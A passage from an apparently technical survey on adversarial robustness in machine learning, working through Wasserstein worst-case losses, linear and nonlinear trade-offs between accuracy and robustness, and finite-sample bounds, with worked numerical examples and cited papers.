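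In the three-point example the mean squared residual is $5/42\approx0.119$, so the root mean square is 0.345. A budget of $\delta=0.1$ adds $0.1\times0.786=0.079$ to the root mean square, so the worst-case loss is $0.424^2\approx0.179$. The adversary moves the inputs to 0.94, 1.88 and 3.10, which enlarges each residual by 23%. The gap between the worst-case and original losses is 0.060, of which 0.054 comes from the first-order term $\delta S_2$ and 0.006 from $\delta^2\|\theta\|_*^2$.

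Stefansson and colleagues also treat the other orders. For every order $p\ge2$, the adversary gains nothing by splitting an example's mass, and the worst-case loss on the sample is the largest value of

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(|r_i|+t_i\,\|\theta\|_*\big)^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N t_i^{\,p}\le\delta^p,\quad t_i\ge0.$$

The pointwise adversary sets every $t_i$ to $\delta$, which gives 0.178 in the example. When the Wasserstein order $p$ is below 2, the worst-case loss is infinite for any nonzero weights and any positive budget, again because the adversary can move a small mass very far. Moving a mass of $\delta^p/R^p over a distance $R$ raises the average loss by roughly $\delta^p\|\theta\|_*^2R^{2-p}$, which grows without limit as $R$ increases. This assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large.

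The closed form also shows that a linear model cannot fit the data without becoming vulnerable. Let $Y$ be the root mean square of the targets, $\rho$ that of the input norms and $e$ that of the residuals, with $e<Y$. The predictions then have a root mean square of at least $Y-e$, and since no prediction exceeds $\|\theta\|_*\|x\|$, the weights must satisfy $\|\theta\|_*\ge(Y-e)/\rho$. Hence

$$G_\delta\ \ge\ 2\delta\,e\,\frac{Y-e}{\rho}+\delta^2\,\frac{(Y-e)^2}{\rho^2}$$

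for every linear model with that error, whatever procedure produced it. In the example the bound is 0.048, against an actual gap of 0.060.

Choosing the weight to minimise the worst-case loss barely helps here. For the order-2 loss at $\delta=0.1$, that weight is 0.778, and it lowers the loss only from 0.1794 to 0.1791.

### Perfect fits and logistic loss

With more input dimensions than examples, a linear model can usually fit every target exactly. The input gradients are then all zero, and only a second-order gap remains. As Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, point out for the pointwise adversary, the worst-case loss of such a model is

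$$V_\delta=\delta^2\,\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

The same value holds for every order from 2 upwards, and it is zero only if the weights are zero.

Suppose three perpendicular inputs of length 1, in a space of many dimensions, have targets 1, 2 and 2. The interpolating weights with the smallest Euclidean length have components 1, 2 and 2 along the three inputs. Their length is 3, so the worst-case loss at a budget of 0.1 is 0.09. Adding a component of size 4 perpendicular to all three inputs leaves the predictions on the sample unchanged and the gradients there at zero, but it raises the length of the weights to 5 and the worst-case loss to 0.25.

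Exact fits do worse on fresh data when the training targets are noisy. An adversary can move a fresh input onto any training input within reach, where an interpolating model reproduces the noise in that example's target. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every estimator that fits the training targets to within a given tolerance, and constructs such an estimator whose risk matches the bound.

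Logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ with margin $m=y\,\theta\cdot x$ and labels $\pm1$, has no exact fit. The norm of its input gradient is $\|\theta\|_*/(1+e^m)$, which is positive at every example for any finite nonzero weights. Optimal weights therefore leave a first-order gap whenever they exist and are nonzero. They do not exist, for example, when the classes are separable. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that in the pointwise worst case the adversary lowers every margin by exactly $\delta\|\theta\|_*$.

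With the same inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the labels $-1$, $+1$ and $+1$, no line through the origin classifies all three correctly, so an optimum exists, at a weight of about 0.73. A pointwise budget of 0.1 raises the average loss at that weight from 0.479 to 0.503.

### Weight decay and the input gradient

Developers often add a penalty on the size of the weights, known as weight decay. It makes it possible to bound the input gradient from below for networks of any depth. Let the first layer be dense, meaning that it multiplies the whole input by a matrix $W$, and let the rest of the network see the input only through $Wx$. Training minimises

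$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i+\frac\lambda2\,\|W\|_F^2,$$

possibly with penalties on other layers, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$.

Multiplying $W$ by $1+t$ has the same effect on the network's output as multiplying every input by $1+t$. At $t=0$, the average loss therefore changes at the rate $\frac1N\sum_i\langle x_i,\nabla_x\ell_i\rangle$, and the penalty changes at the rate $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$. At a stationary point the two rates must add up to zero:

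$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\langle x_i,\nabla_x\ell_i\rangle=-\lambda\,\|W\|_F^2.$$

The argument holds for any differentiable loss and any later layers, including biases. It fails if a skip connection bypasses the first layer, because scaling $W$ is then not equivalent to scaling the input.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, prove a stronger identity between matrices,

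$$W^\top W=-\frac1{\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^N(\nabla_x\ell_i)\,x_i^\top,$$

and adding up its diagonal entries gives the equation above. They multiply the stationarity condition for $W$ by $W^\top$ and apply the chain rule, which works for any layer once the layer's own input replaces $x$. To test the identity, they trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the networks fitted the data closely. At convergence, the entries of the two matrices were highly correlated in every layer. Correlation ignores overall scale, however, so the test confirms the pattern of the entries better than the size of the gradients, which is what a bound on vulnerability needs.

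If no input has norm above $R$, each inner product has size at most $R\,\|\nabla_x\ell_i\|_*$, and so

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\nabla_x\ell_i\|_*\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda\,\|W\|_F^2}{R}.$$

By the first-order formula, the gap on the training sample is then at least $\delta\lambda\|W\|_F^2/R$ up to terms smaller than $\delta$, for every order above 1 at which that formula applies. Because of the minus sign in the identity, shrinking every input towards zero by the fraction $\delta/R$ raises the average loss by this amount to first order, and it stays within the budget. For images scaled so that zero is mid-grey, this reduces contrast. The vulnerability that weight decay forces can therefore involve perturbations quite unlike the targeted ones that make a model classify a dog as a cat.

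On the three-point data with $\lambda=1$, the weight falls from $11/14$ to $22/31\approx0.710$. The input gradients are now $-0.412$, $-0.824$ and $0.183$. Their products with the inputs average $-0.504$, which is minus the square of the weight, as the identity requires. With $R=3$, the lower bound on the mean gradient norm is 0.168, and the actual mean is 0.473. Weight decay makes this positive lower bound provable, but it also slightly reduces the mean norm, which was 0.524 without the penalty.

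Without the penalty, the right-hand side of the identity is zero, so the bound is trivial. Least-squares weights satisfy the identity because its terms cancel, and interpolating weights satisfy it because every gradient is zero. With the penalty, interpolating weights under squared loss are stationary only if $W=0$.

The bound also needs some assurance that $W$ is not tiny. If weight decay applied only to the first layer of a ReLU network, training could shrink $W$ and enlarge the next layer to compensate. With the same penalty on all layers and no biases, this cannot happen. Scaling any one of the $L$ weight matrices by $1+t$ scales the output by $1+t$, so at a stationary point all of them have the same squared norm. If the network has a single output that reaches size $F$ on some training input, and distances are Euclidean, then $F\le R\,\|W\|_F^L$, and the mean gradient norm is at least

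$$\frac\lambda R\Big(\frac FR\Big)^{2/L}.$$

This guarantees that every such network that produces outputs of a given size is vulnerable, but the guaranteed amount is tiny. The bound is about $5\times10^{-7}$ per unit of distance for six weight matrices, $F=1$, $\lambda=10^{-4}$ (the value Boix-Adsera and colleagues used) and an image of length 55, the largest possible in CIFAR-10.

### A threshold below which adversarial training changes nothing

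Adversarial training of a linear model also penalises large weights. At order 2, it minimises the root mean squared residual plus $\delta\|\theta\|_*$. If the budget applies to each coordinate separately, the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the method is the square-root Lasso, a standard tool for finding sparse models.

This penalty behaves differently from weight decay when the model can fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single example with target 1 and an input of length 1. The best weights are a multiple $a$ of the input, and adversarial training minimises $|1-a|+\delta|a|$. Between 0 and 1 this function is a straight line with slope $\delta-1$, so the minimum is at $a=1$, an exact fit, when the budget $\delta$ is below 1, and at $a=0$ when it is above 1. Ridge regression, which adds a squared penalty $\lambda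 a^2$ to the squared error, instead gives $a=1/(1+\lambda)$ and reaches an exact fit only in the limit $\lambda\to0$.

With several examples, the paper on surprises proved that a positive threshold exists, and Ribeiro and colleagues later found its exact value. They assume more dimensions than examples and linearly independent inputs. The interpolating weights $\bar\theta$ with the smallest dual norm then minimise the pointwise worst-case loss if and only if

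$$\delta\le\bar\delta=\frac1{N\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},$$

where $\hat\alpha$ maximises $\sum_i\alpha_iy_i$ subject to $\|\sum_i\alpha_ix_i\|\le1$.

The number $\hat\alpha_i$ is the rate at which $\|\bar\theta\|_*$ changes with the target $y_i$. Suppose the model misses target $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that reduces the norm. This raises $|r_i|$ by $\varepsilon$, but the norm appears in the term $|r_j|+\delta\|\theta\|_*$ for each of the $N$ examples, so its decrease lowers the sum of these terms by $N\delta|\hat\alpha_i|\varepsilon$. Missing a target therefore reduces the worst-case loss only if $N\delta|\hat\alpha_i|>1$ for some example. Because the worst-case loss is convex in the weights, a fit that no small change can improve is optimal overall.

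For the three perpendicular inputs with targets 1, 2 and 2, the norm is $\sqrt{1+4+4}=3$ and its largest rate of change is $2/3$, so $\bar\delta=1/2$. Stefansson and colleagues derive the order-2 threshold, which is $1/(\sqrt N\,\|\hat\alpha\|_2)$ when $\hat\alpha$ is unique. It is never below the pointwise threshold, and here it equals $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$. They also calculate the budget at which zero weights become optimal. Here it is 0.6 for the pointwise adversary and 0.577 for order 2. The two order-2 thresholds are equal, so training switches directly from an exact fit to predicting zero as the budget passes 0.577.

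Up to the threshold, adversarial training returns weights that ordinary interpolation could also have produced. These weights are optimal, so no linear model can have a worst-case training loss below $\delta^2\|\bar\theta\|_*^2$ at such budgets. A developer could remove the gap by setting all weights to zero, but the loss would then equal the mean squared target.

The experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues match the theorem. With 60 examples and 200 Gaussian features, the training error of ridge regression and the Lasso fell gradually as the penalty weakened, while that of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at $\bar\delta$. With more features, $\bar\delta$ rose. They also prove an upper bound for fresh data, which works out to

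$$\sqrt{V_\delta(\bar\theta;P)}-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\,r^2}\ \le\ \delta\,\|\bar\theta\|_*$$

for the pointwise adversary. More features can thus make the minimum-norm fit more robust, provided that the norm it minimises is the one that matches the attack. If training minimises the Euclidean norm and the attacker may change every coordinate, their upper bound grows with the square root of the dimension.

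When the targets are noisy, a budget below the threshold may be too small to be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a guarantee on prediction error that requires a minimum budget. With Gaussian noise and enough examples, that minimum is above $\bar\delta$, where the model no longer interpolates.

### The trade-off for linear predictors

Other linear weights might combine a low population loss with a small gap. Mehrabi and colleagues measured how far this is possible for the order-2 adversary with unlimited data by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary and worst-case losses and varying the weighting. Every solution is either zero or a ridge estimator with a penalty that depends on the budget and the weighting. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the targets are $y=\theta_0\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the solutions are scaled-down copies of $\theta_0$.

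Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, had already found the corresponding curve for the pointwise adversary and Gaussian inputs. Its worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_P\,r^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\delta\,\|\theta\|\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\,r^2}+\delta^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

It differs from the order-2 formula only in the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, the ratio of the mean size of a Gaussian residual to its root mean square. For $\sigma=\|\theta_0\|=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, the two formulas give:

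| Weights | Ordinary loss | Worst case, order 2 | Worst case, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0$ | 1.00 | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| $0.80\,\theta_0$ | 1.04 | 2.02 | 1.85 |
| $0.52\,\theta_0$ (best pointwise) | 1.23 | 1.87 | 1.76 |
| $0.42\,\theta_0$ (best order 2) | 1.33 | 1.87 | 1.77 |
| $0$ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The most accurate weights do worse under attack than a model that always predicts zero. The best compromise against the order-2 adversary raises the ordinary loss by a third and still has a worst-case loss of 1.87, slightly below the zero model's 2.00.

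Under the order-2 formula, no useful linear model is left once $\delta\ge\|\theta_0\|/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\|\theta_0\|^2}$, because zero weights are then optimal. This threshold is always below 1 when there is noise. Inputs with 3,072 such coordinates have a typical length of 55, so a budget of less than 2% of that length is enough to make zero weights optimal.

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, extend the pointwise analysis to any norm and to correlated Gaussian inputs. They show that the weights $w$ that minimise the excess ordinary loss plus $\delta^2\|w\|_*^2$ have the lowest possible adversarial loss up to a constant factor. In the table, these weights are $0.80\,\theta_0$. Their pointwise loss of 1.85 is about 5% above the best, and their excess ordinary loss is 0.04, so staying within a constant factor of the optimum requires no greater loss of accuracy than that.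 The constant matters in practice, because removing the last 5% would add a further 0.19 to the ordinary loss.

With finite data, the effect of adversarial training on ordinary loss depends on the sample size. Javanmard and colleagues let the numbers of examples and weights grow in proportion. Adversarial training improved the ordinary loss when there were fewer examples than weights, but made it worse when there were many more. In the second case, the trade-off curve also approached the one for unlimited data.

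A model can be vulnerable even when accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Mehrabi and colleagues also study two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and identity covariance. Among linear classifiers, the one in the direction of $\mu$ has both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest error under attack by an order-2 adversary with Euclidean distances. If $\mu$ has length 2 and the budget is 0.5, this attack raises the classifier's error from 2.3% to about 28%. The pointwise adversary with the same budget raises it to 6.7%.

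Mehrabi and colleagues studied a simple nonlinear model, a network with one hidden layer of random, untrained units, using the first-order formula for the gap. As they widened the layer from 250 to 1,000 units, both losses fell, but the trade-off between them did not shrink.

### Whether nonlinear predictors escape

A bound for arbitrary functions comes from Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*. For squared loss and the pointwise adversary, every predictor $f$ satisfies

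$$\mathbb{E}(f(x)-y)^2+\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|v\|\le\delta}(f(x+v)-y)^2\ \ge\ \frac13\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|v\|\le\delta}(f(x+v)-f(x))^2.$$

If a small move changes the prediction a lot, the prediction must be far from the target either before the move or after it. If the two errors are $a$ and $b$, then $a^2+b^2\ge(a-b)^2/2$, which improves the constant from one third to one half. Bahmani proves similar bounds for classification, for the probability a model assigns to each class and for its error rate.

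For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and Euclidean distances, the bound implies that the worst-case loss cannot stay comparable to the noise when the budget $\delta$ is much larger than $\sigma/\|\theta_0\|$, unless the signal is weak. The order-2 formula gives the same scale, since $(\sigma+\delta\|\theta_0\|)^2$ is comparable to $\sigma^2$ only while $\delta\|\theta_0\|$ is not much larger than $\sigma$. If the adversary may instead change every coordinate by up to $\delta$, the critical budget shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions for a fixed ratio of signal to noise.

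Bahmani's inequality is numerically loose. For the weights $\theta_0$ in the table, the ordinary and pointwise losses add up to 3.05, whereas the right-hand side is 0.08, or 0.125 with the better constant. The inequality also does not determine whether some accurate predictor changes little over short distances.

To address that gap, Bahmani divides how much a predictor varies over the whole population by how much it varies within distance $\delta$ of a typical input. If this ratio has an upper limit for a class of predictors, no predictor in the class can follow strongly varying targets without also changing over short distances. Linear models have such a limit because their slope is the same everywhere, but there is no limit for a class containing functions that are flat around the data points and change only between them.

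This freedom greatly reduces the worst-case loss on the three-point data. Let $f(x) = x$ between 1 and 2, with $f(x) = 1$ below 1 and $f(x) = 2$ above 2. This function fits all three targets exactly. Moving an input by a distance $t$ raises its loss by at most $t^2$, so with a budget of 0.1 the order-2 worst-case loss is 0.01, compared with 0.179 for the best linear model. Against the pointwise adversary, the worst-case loss of $f$ is 0.007, and a predictor that fits the targets and is also flat within 0.1 of each example reduces it to zero.

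No predictor can get an order-2 loss below 0.01, because the midpoint attack on classifiers also works here. Any prediction at $x=1.5$ misses one of the targets 1 and 2 by at least 0.5, and moving 4% of the total mass from the example with that target to $x=1.5$ produces a loss of at least $0.04\times0.5^2=0.01$.

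## From the population to the sample: when a nonzero gradient must appear in the data

A model whose input gradients are nonzero on average over the population has a positive population gap, by the first-order formula. The gap could still be smaller on a finite sample, either because the sample happens to miss the inputs with large gradients or because training has flattened the loss at the sampled examples. The first effect, which is due to chance, is easy to control on its own.

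### A model fixed in advance

Take a model whose weights do not depend on the sample. Let its gradient norms lie between 0 and 2, with a population mean of 0.5. The norms $g_1,\dots,g_N$ at the sampled inputs are then independent draws from one distribution, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i\le 0.5-t\Big)\ \le\ \exp\Big(-\frac{2Nt^2}{2^2}\Big).$$

For $t=0.25$ the right-hand side is $e^{-N/32}$, which falls below 1% once $N$ exceeds $32\ln 100\approx147.4$. With 148 examples, the sample mean is therefore at least 0.25 with probability above 99%, whatever the input dimension.

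The pointwise adversary can then raise the average loss on the sample by at least $0.25\,\delta$ to first order. If the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, curvature reduces the gain from a move of length $\delta$ in the steepest direction by at most $K\delta^2/2$, so the sample gap is at least $0.25\,\delta-K\delta^2/2$. For $K=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, this lower bound is 0.02.

Hoeffding's inequality needs an upper limit on the gradient norms. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, uses a bound that needs only a finite fourth moment. It concerns the root mean square $S_2$, which governs the gap for the order-2 adversary. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

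$$S_2(P_N)^2\ \ge\ \Big(1-\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2t}{N}}\Big)\,S_2(P)^2,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^4\big)^{1/2}}{\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^2}.$$

The ratio $\sigma$ is large when a few inputs account for most of the gradient. If 1% of inputs have the same nonzero gradient norm and the rest have none, $\sigma$ is 10, however large that norm is. The bound then requires 3,685 examples to guarantee, with probability 99%, that the sample's mean squared gradient norm is at least half the population's. At least 459 are necessary however the bound is proved, because with fewer the chance of drawing none of the rare inputs exceeds 1%, and a sample without them has zero gradient at every example.

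### Weights fitted to the same sample

Training breaks the independence that both inequalities require, because the weights are chosen to fit these particular examples. In the extreme case, when the model interpolates the training data under squared loss, the loss gradient is zero at every training input.

In least squares, this effect fades as the sample grows. When $D$ weights are fitted to $N$ examples with Gaussian inputs and linear targets with noise of variance $v$, the mean squared residual averages $v(1-D/N)$ on the training sample and $v\,(1+D/(N-D-1))$ on fresh data. The gradient norm is $2|r|\,\|\theta\|_*$, so its root mean square differs between sample and population by the same factor as that of the residual $r$. With 100 weights, the sample value is about 90% of the population value for 1,000 examples, half for 200, and zero for 100.

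If training chooses among $M$ candidates, each with gradient norms as above, the probability that the bound fails for at least one of them is at most $Me^{-N/32}$. For a million candidates, 590 examples are therefore enough. But a network with $D$ weights, each stored in 16 bits, has up to $2^{16D}$ possible settings, and covering them all takes about 355 examples per weight. Image classifiers usually don't have enough examples for this, since they have more weights than training images.

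Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations*, prove a bound that does not count weights. They assume that the data lie in a bounded open subset of $d$-dimensional space and that the losses in the class share the following properties:

- Their values have a common bound, and their Lipschitz constants are at most $L$.
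- Their gradients are Hölder continuous, meaning that between points a distance $r$ apart the gradient changes by at most $Cr^k$, for some $k$ between 0 and 1.
- Their population mean gradient norms are at least some constant $c>0$.

Then for any $\eta>0$ and large enough $N$, with probability at least $1-\eta$, every loss in the class satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\nabla\ell(z_i)\|_*\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla\ell\|_*-A\,N^{-k/(2k+d)}-L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\eta)}{N}},$$

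where $z_i$ is the $i$-th example and $A$ does not depend on $N$. Because the inequality holds for all losses at once, it also holds for the one that training selects.

The last term is ordinary sampling error, which is 0.065 for $L=2$, $\eta=0.01$ and 10,000 examples. The middle term accounts for choosing the model after seeing the data. To derive it, Kwon and colleagues approximate every possible gradient-norm function to within $u$ by one from a finite list. The logarithm of the list's length grows like $u^{-d/k}$, so a finer approximation needs a longer list. Balancing the approximation error against the length of the list gives the rate $N^{-k/(2k+d)}$.

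This rate is extremely slow in high dimension. For $k=1$, halving the middle term takes 8 times as many examples in one dimension, 4,096 times as many in ten, and $2^{3074}$ times as many for CIFAR-10 images. One reason is that the list has to cover all bounded Hölder functions, including many that no model in the class could produce. If the models have $D$ weights and their gradients vary smoothly with those weights, a covering argument like Gao's gives an error of order $\sqrt{D/N}$, up to logarithmic factors.

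The bound is consistent with interpolation when $N$ is small, because the right-hand side is then negative and the inequality holds trivially. Once the right-hand side is positive, no model in the class can have a zero gradient at every example, so none can fit the data exactly under squared loss.

Requiring a common constant $c$ rules out any class that contains constant models or models arbitrarily close to them. Kwon and colleagues remark that a single loss has a positive mean gradient norm unless it is constant. This is slightly too strong, because a loss can be flat wherever the data lie and vary only elsewhere. In their example of sparse networks with logistic loss, they assume that the mean gradient norm of the network's score is above a constant, and cite their experiments in support. The norm of the loss gradient is that of the score gradient multiplied by a factor that can be as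 low as $1/(1+e^F)$ if scores reach $F$. For $F=10$ this factor is 0.000045, so a class of confident networks may have a positive $c$ that is too small to matter.

### From the sample gap to the population gap

The proof by Kwon and colleagues bounds the difference between sample and population in both directions, so a mean gradient on the training sample carries over to fresh data if it exceeds the error terms. The guarantee from weight decay, about $5\times10^{-7}$ per unit of distance in the example with six weight matrices, is far too small to exceed them. Even for a fixed model with gradient norms below 1, using Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee half that value on fresh data with 99% probability would take about $4\times10^{13}$ examples.

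Another approach uses no gradients. If the Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $P_N$ is at most $r$, the triangle inequality gives, for every loss,

$$V_\delta(\theta;P_N)\le V_{\delta+r}(\theta;P)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_\delta(\theta;P)\le V_{\delta+r}(\theta;P_N).$$

In particular, the ordinary population loss is at most the worst-case loss in a ball of radius $r$ around the sample. But $r$ then shrinks only as fast as $P_N$ converges to $P$, which is slow in high dimension. In the first such guarantee for finite samples, which Gao credits to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, $r$ is of order $N^{-1/\max(2,d)}$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this factor is 0.9965, so apart from constants the ball is hardly smaller than for a single image. With the same $N$, the factor would be 0.34 in ten dimensions and 0.0045 at the rate $1/\sqrt N$.

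The ball needs to be this large only to contain $P$ itself. Gao's weaker requirement is that, for every loss in a given class, the worst-case loss in the ball exceed the population loss, up to a small remainder. For Wasserstein orders between 1 and 2, a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is then enough, up to logarithms.

The argument turns sampling error into an adversary. For the sample average to fall well below the population average, the sample must look as if it came from some other distribution $Q$ with a lower average loss. The probability of this is roughly $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$, where KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how much $Q$ differs from $P$. Gao assumes that $P$ satisfies a transport-information inequality,

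$$W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}\quad\text{for every }Q,$$

so any $Q$ that the sample could plausibly resemble is also close to $P$ in Wasserstein distance. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the sample average is then too low by no more than an adversary with budget $\sqrt{\tau t/N}$ could achieve by moving $P$ so as to *reduce* the loss. For order 2 and a fixed model whose gradient has Lipschitz constant $K$, this gives

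$$\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{P_N}\ell+\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{N}}\;S_2(P)+\frac{K\tau t}{N}.$$

The standard normal distribution satisfies the order-2 inequality with $\tau=2$ in every dimension. With 10,000 examples and 99% probability, the middle term is $0.030\,S_2(P)$. The order-1 inequality holds for every distribution on a bounded set, but $\tau$ grows with the square of the set's diameter.

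Extending the bound to trained weights makes it depend on the model again. The covering argument gives a radius of order $\sqrt{D/N}$ for $D$ weights, again up to logarithms. A finer analysis removes $D$ in some cases, such as linear prediction with Euclidean distances. For a network with one hidden layer, however, Gao's radius still grows with the square root of the layer's width. Even in the linear case, the constants contain an upper bound on the mean squared length of the inputs, so the guarantee is independent of dimension only if inputs do not get longer as the dimension rises.

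Gao's results bound the ordinary population loss. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, also compare the worst-case losses. They assume a bounded, closed data space and continuous losses, which may have kinks, so their theorem covers ReLU networks. In terms of distance, they show that

$$V_{\delta_-}(\theta;P)\ \le\ V_\delta(\theta;P_N)\ \le\ V_{\delta_+}(\theta;P),\qquad \delta_\pm^{\,p}=\delta^p\pm\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N},$$

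for all weights at once, where each inequality holds with probability at least $1-\eta$ over a range of budgets. The transport cost must be finite and continuous. This excludes the pointwise adversary, and changing a label must have a finite price.

Subtracting the ordinary population loss from the right-hand inequality gives a lower bound on the population gap:

$$G_{\delta_+}(\theta;P)\ \ge\ G_\delta(\theta;P_N)-\big(\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell-\mathbb{E}_{P_N}\ell\big).$$

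If the gap on the training sample exceeds the difference between the fresh and training losses, there must therefore also be a gap on fresh data, at a slightly larger budget. For smooth losses and order 2, Gao bounds that difference by $\rho_N S_2(P_N)$ plus smaller terms, where $\rho_N$ is the radius of order $\sqrt{D/N}$. The sample gap is about $\delta S_2(P_N)$, so subtracting the bound leaves roughly $(\delta-\rho_N)\,S_2(P_N)$. The adversary's budget $\delta$ must then exceed $\rho_N$, which is a demanding condition for a network with more weights than examples.

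The constants of Le and Malick are large. Suppose the losses are at most 1, the complexity of the class (which grows like $\sqrt D$) is only 1, and the multiplier on the transport cost in the dual formula never falls below 1. Then $\alpha$ is about 295 for $\eta=0.01$, and the left-hand inequality applies at $\delta=1$ only with more than 87,000 examples. The smallest budget it covers also shrinks slowly as $N$ grows. At order 2, the condition $\delta^2>\alpha/\sqrt N$ makes this budget fall like $N^{-1/4}$, whereas Gao's radius falls like $N^{-1/2}$.

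### The critical radius and flat losses

At large budgets the guarantees become empty. For each loss in the class, Le and Malick calculate the average cost of moving the data to the nearest point where that loss is highest. The smallest of these averages is the critical radius

$$\rho_{\rm crit}=\inf_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\min\big\{c(z,z'):\ z'\text{ maximises }\ell(\theta;\cdot)\big\}\Big],$$

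where $c$ is the transport cost, for example the $p$-th power of the distance.

If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the only loss is $\ell(x)=x$, the maximum is at 1 and the mean distance to it is 0.5. An order-1 adversary with a budget of 0.5 can move all the mass there, so the worst-case loss is 1. Bounding the population loss by 1 is then trivial, because no input has a higher loss. In a larger class, the bound becomes trivial for at least one loss as soon as $\delta^p$ reaches $\rho_{\rm crit}$. The two-sided comparison above holds only up to about a quarter of the critical radius and requires a sample size of at least a constant divided by $\rho_{\rm crit}^2$.

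If the class contains a constant loss, every point is a maximum and the critical radius is zero. Le and Malick exclude this case by assumption, arguing that a predictor with zero loss everywhere is unrealistic. The guarantee is unnecessary for a constant loss, because its sample and population averages are equal. The proof fails because it divides the sampling error by the Lagrange multiplier on the transport constraint, which is zero when an adversary cannot increase the loss. As losses approach a constant, the multiplier can approach zero and $\alpha$ can grow without limit.

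The effect is severe even for logistic regression. If the squared length of the weights lies between 1 and 9 and the data lie in a ball of diameter 1, Le and Malick's lower bound on the dual multiplier is $1/(8(1+e^9))$, about 0.000015. With this value, $\alpha$ exceeds $4\times10^{11}$.

Gao's order-2 theorems for trained weights require the ratio $\sigma$ to be bounded over the whole class. This excludes constant losses, because $\sigma$ is undefined when all gradients are zero. Multiplying a loss by a small number does not change $\sigma$, so gradients may be small as long as they are not concentrated on very few inputs. The condition is needed because a sample can miss those few inputs. Suppose a loss is zero except on about 1% of the inputs, where it rises steeply. A sample of 100 examples misses that region with probability 37%. The sample loss and all sample gradients are then zero,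 and a small ball around the sample may not reveal that the population loss is positive.

### Central limit theorems for the best possible classifier

The guarantees so far hold for a class of models and can be very loose. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, instead derive the exact limiting distribution of one quantity, the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could achieve. (These are not the Kim and Kwon of the 2020 paper.) A classifier $f$ assigns a probability $f_y(x)$ to each class, and the adversary pays for transport instead of having a fixed budget:

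$$R(P)=\inf_f\ \sup_Q\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[1-f_y(x)]-C(P,Q)\big\}.$$

The infimum is over all measurable classifiers, so $R(P)$ depends on the data and the adversary, not on any particular trained network. One example of the cost $C$ is the mean of $(\|x-x'\|/\varepsilon)^p$, where $p>1$, the distance is Euclidean, and $\varepsilon$ sets the adversary's strength.

The first theorem states that $\sqrt N\,\big(R(P_N)-\mathbb{E}R(P_N)\big)$ converges to a normal distribution with mean zero if the cost is strictly convex and grows faster than linearly with distance, and the dual problem has a unique solution. The variance of the limit is the variance of this solution over the data. Kim and Kwon prove that the solution is unique for two classes if each has a density and a connected support, and if the optimal attack leaves some of the data unmatched with the other class.

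This theorem is centred on the expected sample value, which may differ from $R(P)$. The second theorem is centred on the population value, but for data smoothed by adding random noise to every input. It requires the noise to have a sufficiently smooth density, the inputs to have light enough tails, and the smoothed distribution to have a unique dual solution.

For proving vulnerability, the bias in the first theorem is on the safe side. For any fixed classifier, the penalised worst-case risk is an average over examples, so its expected sample value equals its population value. Choosing the best classifier for the sample can only lower the result, and hence $\mathbb{E}R(P_N)\le R(P)$. Moreover, replacing one example changes $R(P_N)$ by at most $1/N$. McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, then gives with 99% probability

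$$R(P)\ \ge\ R(P_N)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln100}{2N}},$$

without any condition on uniqueness or smoothness. For 10,000 examples the last term is 0.015. The central limit theorem can replace it with $2.33\,s/\sqrt N$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the limit. Since $s$ is at most 0.5, this is at most 0.012 and may be much less, but it holds only approximately and $s$ has to be estimated.

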